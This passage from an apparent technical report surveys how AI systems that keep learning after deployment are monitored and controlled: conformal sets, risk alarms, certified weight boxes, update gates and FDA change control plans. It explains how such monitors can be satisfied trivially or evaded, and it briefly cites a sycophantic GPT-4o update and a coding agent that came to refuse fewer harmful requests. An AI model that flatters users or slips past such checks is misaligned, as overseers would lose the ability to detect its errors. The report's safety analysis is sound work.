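If the level starts at the target of 0.1 and the step is 0.02, the right-hand side is $0.92/(0.02\,T) = 46/T$. The share of misses is then within 0.046 of the target after 1,000 cases, or at most 14.6%, and at most about 10.5% after 10,000. The same settings limit a run of misses to 56. The level can never exceed 1.002, and 56 misses in a row would bring it below 0 from there, so the 57th set would include everything.

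The derivation uses no probabilities and no facts about the model, so the bound still holds if the developer retrains the model after every case or replaces it.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive error level on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, refitting their forecasting model as new prices arrived and aiming for 90% coverage. With a fixed error level, coverage sometimes strayed far from 90% for long periods, as it did for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage averaged over two years differed from 90% by about as much as would be expected from chance alone. They also replayed county results from the 2020 US presidential election, ordered from east to west. Coverage with a fixed level dropped when the count moved into a new time zone, but the adaptive level largely prevented this.

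### Satisfying the bound with useless sets

The guarantee concerns only how often the sets miss, so a method can meet it with sets that contain no information. Suppose a method ignores its input and repeatedly gives nine all-inclusive sets followed by one empty set. It misses exactly one case in ten, and after $T$ cases its error rate is within $0.9/T$ of the target, which is much closer than the $46/T$ in the bound.

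The adaptive method itself behaves almost like this if the step is too large. With a step of 10, the bound improves to $1.09/T$. Starting from a level of 0.1, one ordinary set that contains the answer raises the level to 1.1, so the next set is empty and misses. The miss lowers the level to $-7.9$, and the next eight sets include every possible answer before the level returns to 0.1. Only one set in ten, or slightly more, depends on the input.

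Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005, which gives steadier sets but a weaker bound of $181/T$. They also proved that under further assumptions, including a particular model of how the environment changes, the error rate at individual steps is close to the target on average if the changes are small. Without such assumptions, the bound doesn't limit the probability of an error on the next case. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream. The average can also hide a group of users whose answers the sets nearly always miss.

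Later work has tried to make the sets adapt faster without becoming erratic. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) lists four methods that deal with the choice of step size, and addresses a different cause of delay. The usual method bases the width of a set on the model's past errors, even if the model has since changed. Jun and Ohn recalculate those errors with the current model whenever a new case arrives. Their intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage still close to the target. The method is not ready-made for large language models, because the recalculation is practical only for certain models, such as kernel ridge regression, for which a formula gives the result of leaving out one case without retraining.

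### Robots that adjust their caution

An adaptive error level can also control how cautiously a robot acts. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) gives a robot one policy for its task and another for staying safe. A learned function scores how safe each proposed action is, and the robot switches to the safe policy if the score, minus a margin for error, is too low. The margin grows when the scores prove too high. In simulations of a car and of a navigation task, this method led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold did.

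Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee. In the long run, task actions break the learned safety limit on at most about a fraction $\alpha$ of steps, but early violations are part of the feedback that makes the robot more careful. If $\alpha$ is 10% and the robot makes ten decisions a second, it could average one violation a second. The guarantee is weaker over short runs. With a step size of 0.02, the error rate over the first 100 decisions is only guaranteed to be within 0.46 of the 10% target, so more than half of those decisions could be errors.

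The feedback can also be misleading. Huriot and colleagues compare one safety score with another that comes from the same learned function. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, object that two such scores can match while both are wrong. They instead compare the state that the robot's model predicted with the state inferred from its next observation. In a simulation, they added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car crashed with the filters they compared against, which reacted too little. With their method, the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the area, and the car steered away in time.

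Cao and Bansal also limit the robot's margin of caution, because too large a margin makes it consider impossible situations. They choose this limit from earlier runs, so their guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with those. A run on a surface that is slippery in a new way may not meet this condition.

### Alarms that stay valid under constant checking

A developer can monitor a learning system's error rate and intervene if it gets too high. An ordinary confidence interval is unsuitable for repeated checks because it is valid only if the number of cases is chosen in advance. Someone who runs a test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm, and that chance approaches 100% as the checks continue.

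A confidence sequence solves this problem with intervals that are all valid together, however long one watches. A simple way to build one is to divide the permitted error probability $\delta$ between all the checks, giving $\delta/(t(t+1))$ to the check after case $t$. These shares add up to exactly $\delta$, since $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac1{12} + \dots = 1$. If $\hat{r}_t$ is the average loss so far, with each loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound

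$$L_t = \hat{r}_t - \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(t(t+1)/\delta\right)}{2t}}.$$

With $\delta = 5\%$ and 10,000 cases, the bound lies 0.033 below the observed average. For a single check it would lie 0.012 below, so constant checking nearly triples the margin. The formula still works if each update depends on earlier cases, but $L_t$ then bounds the average risk of the versions that people used.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built an alarm from a tighter sequence, which takes the variability of the losses into account. They wanted it to ignore harmless changes in the data and respond only to a real increase in errors. Let $R_0$ be the model's risk on the original data, $R_k$ its risk on the $k$-th case in use, and $\varepsilon$ an increase that the developer is willing to tolerate. The alarm tests

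$$H_0: \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k \le R_0 + \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } t \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k > R_0 + \varepsilon \;\text{ for some } t.$$

The developer calculates an upper bound $U$ on $R_0$ from labelled test data before release. The alarm sounds as soon as $L_t > U + \varepsilon$. Under $H_0$, this can happen only if $U$ is too low or some $L_t$ is too high. Allowing a 2.5% chance for each error limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. The method requires bounded losses and independent cases, but the distribution of cases may change in any way. It also requires the correct answers, though they can arrive late.

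The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed ones. A monitor that never sounds an alarm satisfies it, so the absence of an alarm is not by itself evidence that a system is safe. To get such evidence, developers can add the margin to the observed average instead of subtracting it. If 5% of 10,000 cases were errors, the simple formula gives an upper bound of 8.3% on the average risk so far, though the next version could still be much worse.

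### How slowly an average moves

A long good record delays the alarm. Suppose a system has handled 10,000 cases with an error rate of 5% when an update raises the rate to 40%, and the developer wants to know if the average exceeds 10%. After $n$ more cases the expected average is

$$\frac{500 + 0.4\,n}{10{,}000 + n},$$

which passes 10% only when $n$ reaches about 1,670. By then the new version has made nearly 670 errors. The alarm comes later still, because the lower bound also has to pass 10%. With the simple formula above and $\delta = 5\%$, this takes about 2,900 cases and almost 1,200 errors.

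Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starting a new test at every case and sounding the alarm when any of them does. The test that starts at the update has no earlier cases with few errors to offset the errors that follow. But every added test is another chance for a false alarm, so each must be much stricter. If each has a false-alarm probability of at most 0.00001, the probability of a false alarm within the first 10,000 cases is at most 10%, as long as the error rate never exceeds 10%. The test that starts at the update would then sound after about 117 cases and 47 errors, instead of after 2,900 cases. The drawback is that the false-alarm probability keeps adding up as tests are added, so the developer no longer has a limit on it that holds forever.

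Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the update raised the error rate to 13% instead of 40%, the same strict test would need about 17,200 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), which uses confidence sequences that run backwards in time, likewise finds that the expected delay grows as the increase in risk gets smaller. Slight declines with each update are therefore harder to detect than a sudden failure.

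### Models that adapt without labels

Some systems learn in use without feedback on whether their predictions were right. In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on the new inputs alone. TENT, a well-known method, adjusts part of an image classifier so that its predictions become more confident. This often helps when the images change, for example by becoming noisy. But a classifier that gives every input the same answer with complete certainty is as confident as possible, and adaptation can end in almost exactly that state, which researchers call collapse.

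Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended the alarm to such models. If $p_0$ is the original model and $p_k$ the version in use at step $k$, the new null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k) \le R_0(p_0) + \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } t,$$

and the alternative is that the average exceeds this limit at some $t$. The comparison is always with the original model on the original data, so the standard doesn't fall as the model changes.

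Since nobody labels the new cases, Schirmer and colleagues replace errors with a proxy, the model's uncertainty. This is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to its preferred answer. An answer counts as uncertain if this number is above a threshold. The true error rate equals the share of uncertain answers, minus the share that are uncertain but correct, plus the share that are confident but wrong. Write $F_k$ for the share of uncertain but correct answers at step $k$, $F_0$ for the same share at release, and $M_k$ for the share of confident but wrong answers. Schirmer and colleagues assume that

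$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} F_k \le F_0 + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} M_k \;\text{ for every } t.$$

The average error rate is therefore at least the average share of uncertain answers minus $F_0$. If 4% of answers were uncertain but correct at release and 30% are uncertain in use, at least 26% of answers must be wrong. A confidence sequence for the share of uncertain answers turns this bound into an alarm, with the same kind of limit on false alarms as before.

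The assumption protects only against false alarms. If a model's confidence falls on answers that are still correct, the assumption fails and the alarm may sound for no reason. If the model starts giving wrong answers with high confidence, the assumption holds easily, but the alarm may not sound because few answers are uncertain. To reduce this risk, Schirmer and colleagues run each new version on 1,000 labelled examples from the original data and choose the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The method therefore needs no labels for data seen in use, but it does require retesting each version on old labelled data.

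In the experiments, Schirmer and colleagues tolerated an increase of 5 percentage points in the error rate and a 20% chance of a false alarm. They used four adaptation methods on several streams of images.

| Images | Did the error rate exceed the limit? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no change | No | Silent |
| Photographs with severe noise | Yes, immediately | Within 25 batches of 32 images |
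| School portraits from later decades | Yes | Sounded |
| Satellite images from later years | No, though it rose | Silent |

A simpler alarm, which treated the uncertainty as if it were the loss, did worse. It sounded on the unchanged photographs with one adaptation method and missed the increase on the school portraits with every method.

Schirmer and colleagues also deliberately caused a collapse by running TENT with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy photographs. After a few updates the model put every image in the same class, and the alarm sounded soon afterwards. The alarm probably worked because the model was retested on old labelled examples. A collapsed model gets almost all of these wrong too, so the new threshold should mark nearly every answer as suspect. The alarm would have more difficulty detecting a model that still did well on the old examples but had become confidently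 wrong about new ones.

The proxy also failed for methods that adapt only the last layer of the classifier, where its lower bound was so loose that the alarm missed severe shifts. Measuring how far an image lay from the model's typical example of each class gave a tighter bound. A developer can't easily tell in advance which proxy will work, because checking the assumption requires labels from the period of use. The assumption nearly always held in the experiments, with slight violations in the first few steps and a lasting one for a model that did not adapt.

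### Adding a few labels

A small number of correct answers can replace the assumption about the proxy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with labels from another model, such as a language model acting as a judge. The judge estimates the error rate on many cases, and people label a few others to measure how far off the judge is. Suppose the judge finds errors in 3% of 10,000 outputs. On a random sample of 200 other outputs, the judge finds errors in 4% and people find them in 9%. The corrected estimate is $3\% + (9\% - 4\%) = 8\%$.

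This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, so the limit on false alarms holds whatever the judge's quality. A good judge makes the estimate more precise and the alarm faster. The labelled cases must come from the same distribution as the rest. If people label only the outputs that users complain about, the correction will be wrong. Zhang and colleagues monitor a fixed model, but the correction would also work for one that learns, as long as people label fresh outputs from each new version.

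### What the guarantees require and what they allow

| Method | Feedback | What the guarantee limits | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | The loss of every candidate on each case | Average loss compared with the best candidate | Every candidate is bad, or errors come in long runs |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The correct answer to each case | Distance of the long-run error rate from its target | The sets are useless, or errors fall on one group |
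| Risk monitoring | The loss, or a proxy for it | Probability of a false alarm | The alarm comes late or not at all |

All of these results are about averages and depend on what the developer counts as a loss. For example, a confidence sequence for users' ratings would have made GPT-4o's sycophantic update look as good as it did in OpenAI's trial. The methods are also easier to apply to a classifier than to a chatbot, since most questions to a chatbot have no single correct answer against which its response can later be checked.

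The amount of harm done before an alarm depends on how many cases a product handles and how quickly it gets feedback. Cursor's code-suggestion model receives 2,900 requests in less than a second, so the main delay is in learning whether the suggestions were good. A hospital that uses a model on 20 patients a day would need about five months to reach 2,900 cases, and six days to reach the 117 needed for the faster alarm. A monitor that forecasts a copy's trajectory might give an earlier warning, but nobody has yet shown that such forecasts work over months of real use. If even a few dozen errors would be unacceptable, the developer has to check each update before it takes effect.

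## Limiting and certifying the updates themselves

An alarm sounds only after some errors have happened. To prevent them, a developer can either limit what learning may change, so that the original test result still applies to later versions, or test each proposed update before anyone uses it.

### A box around the tested weights

Take a model that multiplies three inputs by three weights, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Each input lies between $-1$ and 1. If learning changes the weights by $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$, the change in the total is at most

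$$|\Delta_1 x_1 + \Delta_2 x_2 + \Delta_3 x_3| \le |\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2| + |\Delta_3|.$$

If each weight moves by less than 0.1, the total moves by less than 0.3. A total's distance from zero is called its decision margin. If every total in the test had a margin of at least 0.3, every tested decision stays the same.

This holds after any number of updates and for any training data, including data from an attacker, as long as each weight stays within 0.1 of its value in the test. If each update could instead move each weight by up to 0.1 from its previous value, four updates could reverse a decision with a margin of 1. The earlier bound $R_0 + ke$ also grows with every update because it limits only individual updates.

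Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, extend the idea to neural networks. Let $\theta$ be the weights and $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ the loss on a case, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let $\mathcal{M}(\theta, D')$ be the change that a learning method makes to the weights after seeing new data $D'$. The method is a $\delta$-safe update mechanism if

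$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\phi\big(\theta + \mathcal{M}(\theta, D'), x, y\big)\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } D'.$$

This means the risk on the distribution $P$ never exceeds $\delta$, whatever the new data are. The definition does not require the model to learn anything from the new data, so a method that never changes the model is $\delta$-safe if the original model meets the limit. If the original model exceeds the limit, no method is $\delta$-safe, because $D'$ could be empty.

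To allow some learning, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a locally invariant domain, a connected region $T$ of weight settings that contains $\theta$ and in which every setting has a risk of at most $\delta$. Any learning algorithm becomes $\delta$-safe if the developer projects the weights onto $T$ after each step, moving them to the nearest point in $T$. The simplest region is a box that gives each weight its own permitted interval. If a weight may lie between 0.2 and 0.6 and training pushes it to 0.7, projection sets it back to 0.6.

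### Finding a box and checking it

Interval bound propagation calculates limits on the outputs for all the settings in a box, which would be impossible to test one by one. Suppose the input is 1 and is multiplied by two weights in turn, each between 0.9 and 1.1. The result lies between 0.9 and 1.1 after the first weight, and between 0.81 and 1.21 after the second. For each test case, the method compares the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible score for each other answer. If the right answer still scores higher, no setting in the box gets that case wrong. The certified accuracy is the share of test cases that pass this check. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model once.

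The limits are safe but can be much too wide. For example, if two units carry the same signal, between 0.9 and 1.1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the method treats the signals as unrelated and gives a range from $-0.2$ to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so changes in the early layers widen the final range most. In a deep network, the search may therefore leave those layers almost no room to change.

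Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large box by solving

$$\max_{\alpha} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\left(\delta - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_{\text{IBP}}\big(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i\big)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ lists the ends of the intervals, $|T(\alpha)|$ is the size of the box and $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ is the calculated upper bound on the loss. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while this bound exceeds the limit $\delta$ and shrinks when the bound is within it. The search adjusts $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ in turn. It needs a smooth loss, so it uses the probability that the model gives to the right answer, but the final certificate uses actual accuracy.

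The largest box is not always the most useful, because the search tends to keep widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output. The boxes that left the most useful room for the next task appeared early in the search, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save several boxes along the way and choose among them later.

A certificate on a sample also needs a correction before it applies to the whole distribution. With $N$ independent cases and losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality adds

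$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

to the risk, for a confidence of $1 - \beta$. A certified accuracy of 90% on 1,000 cases supports a claim of 86.1% with 95% confidence. With a single test case the correction exceeds 1, so the guarantee would be empty.

One correction covers every later version in the box, because the worst loss over the box is a single fixed number for each case. If 3,000 fresh cases all passed the interval check, the rule of three would put the failure rate of every version in the box below 0.1%. A company with 1,000 personalised copies could then test the box once instead of testing each copy every day. This works only if the copies share one box and face the same distribution of cases, and if the company did not use the test cases to choose the box.

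If the model learns several tasks, the developer computes a box for each task and allows only weights that lie in every box. For example, if one box allows a weight between 0.2 and 0.6 and another allows it between 0.5 and 0.9, only the range from 0.5 to 0.6 remains. The overlap still contains the current weights, but it can only shrink as tasks are added. A developer who keeps some of the old data can instead compute a new box around the current weights that covers all the tasks together.

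### Experiments with boxes

In the first experiments, a small network learned handwritten digits from the MNIST collection in five pairs, one after another. The network had two convolutional layers and one final layer, which implies fewer than about 65,000 weights. In the hardest version, it had to identify each digit from among all those it had seen so far. Its accuracy was competitive with established methods, which offer no guarantee. When it could also use 15,000 stored examples, it did better than A-GEM, which also stores old data.

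A narrower experiment shows how much learning a box can prevent. After learning one pair, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second when confined to an ordinary box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used some data from the second pair to identify the weights it would need most, left those free to change, and froze the other 82.5%. Accuracy rose to 73%. Without using that data beforehand, the best they achieved was 39%. Developers seldom know in advance what users will teach a system, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to continual learning.

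With the larger models, the researchers updated only the last part and kept the rest fixed. For the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, that part was the classifier at the end of ResNet18, a network with about 11 million weights. When the task was to tell animals from other objects, this approach was more accurate than the competing methods, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy those methods achieved in practice.

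To detect hate speech, they used language models from five companies to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained a single layer on those numbers. They certified the layer on one dataset and then updated it on five others. They did the same for a classifier that labels reviews as negative, neutral or positive, training it first on English and then on other languages. In both experiments the guaranteed accuracy on the first dataset was lower than the measured accuracy, as expected for a worst case, but high enough to be informative. Keeping the updates inside the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data.

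### Agents that keep avoiding old hazards

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies boxes to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Engineers first label every action that might lead directly to an unsafe state. The method then searches for a box of weights in which the agent's preferred action is safe in every state where an unsafe action is available.

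To check this, it adds up the probabilities that the agent gives to the safe actions. Suppose a state has $m$ safe actions with a total probability above $m/(1+m)$. Then at least one of them has a probability above $1/(1+m)$, and all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe. With two safe actions, the total has to exceed two-thirds.

The experiments used two small games. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid bad ones. After each agent had learned one layout and then a second, the researchers retested it on the first. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights but sets no hard limit on them.

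| Result on the first layout after learning the second | Ordinary training | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, hazardous states with a safe choice | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, safe runs | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, hazardous states with a safe choice | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, safe runs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Poisoned Apple, agents trained by the other two methods never touched a bad apple during testing, although they would have done so from about 7% of the hazardous states. Their usual routes did not pass through those states, so observing their play alone would not have revealed the problem.

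In these two games, agents trained with SafeAdapt still learned the second layout well, matching ordinary training. On a larger lake of 8 by 8 squares, however, they reached the goal in 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the other methods.

The guarantee requires a finite list of states and actions, correct labels, at least one safe action in every hazardous state, and an original agent that already passes the check. The agent must also take its preferred action every time instead of choosing at random. Because the check covers every hazardous state, it needs no statistical correction. But it covers only the first layout, so if the agent learns a lake with new holes, the guarantee is only that it would still avoid the old ones.

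### What a box leaves out

These agents had networks with roughly 5,600 and 73,000 weights. The language model that edited its own weights in the experiment described at the start had 27 billion. Nobody has shown that interval bounds stay tight enough to be useful when every layer of a model that size can change. Freezing the large model and training only a small final layer is feasible today, but it limits learning to what that layer can express.

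The certificate also covers only the property that someone wrote down. A box certified for accuracy on hate speech gives no guarantee about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test it could have used to certify its GPT-4o update. Boxes also do not restrict what a system learns by storing information in memory. The coding agent that refused far fewer harmful requests after learning never changed its weights, so it would have stayed inside any box. Its stored strategies changed the model's inputs, and a certificate for prompts without those strategies does not apply to prompts with them.

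### Small losses that add up

A gate is a test that every proposed update must pass before release. Gates work for models of any size and for updates to memory or weights, but each update needs a new test. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that retraining can invalidate the whole safety case for a component, because engineers may not be able to predict the effect of even a small change in the data. They propose working out which parts of the safety case a change affects and repeating only those. This saves effort if the retraining leaves most of a network fixed.

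Even a gate that never makes a mistake can let performance decline. If a model starts with 95% accuracy and the gate accepts any version that is at most 1 percentage point worse than the current one, accuracy could fall to 75% after 20 updates, although every update passed. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved.

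*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates the problem for software that detects a disease, measuring its sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). The gate accepted an update if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved. Each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell, so every two successive updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A gate that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version regularly let the software get worse on both measures.

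If each proposal is instead compared with the original version, software that has improved a lot can lose all those gains and still pass. In a simulation where proposals first improved and then alternately declined and recovered, this gate performed worst. Feng and colleagues solve this by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. If the tests make no errors, each measure then stays within one margin of its best approved value.

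Tests make errors, so Feng and colleagues also give the gate an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals. If 15 bad proposals each have a 5% chance of passing, the expected number is 0.75. Their stricter policy kept this number below 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps, which leaves about 1.3% for each test if the budget is shared equally. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. A second policy allows more errors after the software has demonstrably improved. Both policies prevented the slide in the first simulation. In the second, the simple comparison with the latest version gave better average performance because it approved good updates more readily.

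The error limits assume that each test uses newly collected data and that the patient population stays much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such methods guarantee the error rate only if all the data come from one distribution, and studies rules for approving updates when the population changes.

### Passing the same test too often

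New labelled data are expensive, so developers are tempted to use one test set for many updates. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who exploits this reuse. The initial model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, tested them all on the same 100 cases, and kept changing the model in any direction that had passed. Each test allowed a 10% chance of error and revealed only whether the change had passed.

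In 75% of the runs, the gate approved at least one inferior model. The researchers measured quality by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, the gate's results indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. The developer had found changes that suited those 100 cases by chance.

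If a developer chooses each update after seeing which earlier ones passed, a sequence of 15 updates has $2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$ possible tests. Dividing a total error probability of 10% equally among them leaves 0.0003% for each. This strict threshold prevents overfitting to the test set but also rejects many good updates.

Feng and colleagues recover some of the lost approvals by passing an approved update's share of the budget on to later tests. They also take into account that successive versions make similar errors. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 updates from a developer who retrained on more data, dividing the budget equally led to 2 approvals on average. Passing on the budget raised this to 4.5. The best method raised it to 5.5, and the final model had an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. This method requires the developer to write down an updating procedure in advance, and it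 leads to more approvals when the actual updates stay close to that plan. It suits continual learning because the developer has to specify an update rule anyway.

A gate would have to check 144 versions a month if the system produced one every five hours. Hoeffding's inequality implies that reusing one test set for 144 adaptive tests, with the full correction, requires about 44 times as many test cases as a single test with the same margin. This is still fewer than 144 separate test sets would require.

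When the evidence is weak, Feng and colleagues' gates reject the update, because they require data showing that it is acceptable. A gate that rejects an update only if the data show a statistically significant decline would release it. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 5% to 7% and the developer tests each version on 500 separate cases. Using a one-sided test at the 5% level, the second kind of gate would miss the decline and release the update about six times in ten.

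### Returning to an earlier version

Developers can also keep the last approved version and return to it if an update goes wrong. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, built a prototype for the US Navy, which wants software to track activity on the decks of its ships. Each network in the prototype has a reserved set of weights and an active set that learns. The active set replaces the reserved one only if

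- a human supervisor approves, unless the operator has switched off this requirement;
- the new weights meet the safety and performance standards;
- the old weights fail those standards, or perform worse and the operator has chosen to maximise performance.

Goodman and colleagues tested the prototype on images of rotated digits. A network trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees recognised only 22% of digits rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining during use kept accuracy higher when the rotation changed slowly, but made little difference when the rotation changed quickly. Goodman and colleagues did not test how well the system recovers from a bad update.

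Rollback has the same limits as restoring a saved copy between tests, and the old version may also have become less accurate because the world has changed, as happened with the kidney-injury models. If nobody changes the update rule, the system may also learn the same thing again. For example, resetting the score of the first section's filter to 0.9 would block the request again, but only until six more appeals succeeded.

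### Updates that forget small differences

A developer can also choose an update rule that makes old differences fade. Suppose two copies of a system have different states $z$ and $z'$ but receive the same input $x$, output $y$ and feedback $r$. The rule is contractive if, for some $c$ below 1,

$$|U(z, x, y, r) - U(z', x, y, r)| \le c\,|z - z'|.$$

After $k$ identical steps, the difference is at most $c^k$ times its original size. The logistic map at $r = 4$ instead magnifies small differences.

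Suppose that the filter's score also moves 10% of the way back towards 0.9 each day, before any appeals. If one appeal succeeds every day, the filter passes the request on the ninth day. If one succeeds every second day, the score after each appeal falls towards

$$\frac{0.1539}{1 - 0.729} \approx 0.568$$

and never drops below 0.5, however long this continues. The original filter would have passed the request on the twelfth day. Testers can also ignore old history, since differences shrink by at least 10% a day, and appeals from more than 44 days ago change the score by less than 0.01. They still have to examine scores within 0.01 of the threshold, where even such a small difference can change the output.

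A contractive rule limits how much history testers must consider, but the resulting behaviour can still be bad, for example when many users appeal every day for the wrong reasons. The rule also makes the system forget useful lessons, so a customer who corrects a chatbot once a year would have to make the same correction every time.

Further training of a large neural network is not contractive in general, because two copies can settle in different minima of the loss even on the same data. A developer could instead retrain from the same starting weights, with the same random choices, on only the last three months of data. Older data would then have no direct influence on the weights, but it could still affect them indirectly, because earlier versions of the model trained on it may have shaped what users did in those three months.

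## Rules and proposals for systems that learn after approval

Most safety rules are written for products that stay the same after a regulator approves them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker that later changes the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety generally has to apply again, so a device that learned from every patient could need a new application every day.

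### Approving changes in advance

The FDA proposed a way round this in a 2019 discussion paper. The paper separated "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use, from "adaptive" ones, which do. According to Digital Watch's *US FDA issues action plan for AI and machine learning-based software*, the FDA acknowledged in the paper that the traditional rules were not designed for adaptive technologies. Under the proposal, a maker describes future changes in a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

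The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for a three-part plan. The December 2024 version describes each part in detail.

| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or people will make it, and whether all devices will change in the same way |
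| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, release it and inform users |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks |

The changes have to be specific enough to test. A maker of software that reads chest X-rays could plan to retrain it on more images from the same kinds of patient, or to extend it to images from another company's scanner. It could not use the plan to turn the software into a test for a different disease, because the device has to keep its intended use. If a new version fails the tests in the protocol, the maker cannot release it under the plan. A maker that departs from the plan risks an injunction or the seizure of its devices.

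Under such a plan, the FDA approves a gate, like those in the previous section, and the maker operates it, so nobody has to predict what the device will learn. How well the gate protects patients depends on its tests. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, updated it under a change control plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and its results for subgroups of patients could not be materially worse than the previous version's. The fixed targets guard against a gradual decline in overall accuracy, but a subgroup's results could still get slightly worse with each update unless that subgroup also has a fixed target.

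The law contains a similar safeguard for new products. Most makers of AI devices bring them to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before those changes. Otherwise, each generation of devices could be slightly worse than the last. The changed version can serve as a comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

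### How many devices use these plans

The FDA's guidance also covers updates that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". It places devices on a scale, from locked ones that change once a year or less to adaptive ones that change continuously. Copies of a device may all change together, or each may adapt to the patients at one hospital. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests limiting how far a device may change itself and advises makers to discuss their plans with the agency first.

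It is unclear whether any authorised device learns continuously. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service identifies none that learn continuously. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. Continuous learning therefore seems to be rare, if it happens at all, although makers may not report every update.

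Change control plans, which the FDA describes as optional, are also uncommon. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. If both counts were right, only 15 devices authorised in 2023 and 2025 combined would have had plans, so the studies probably used different lists or criteria.

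Outsiders can't always see what a plan permits. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of the plans in the larger study publicly covered all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers to using them have not been identified.

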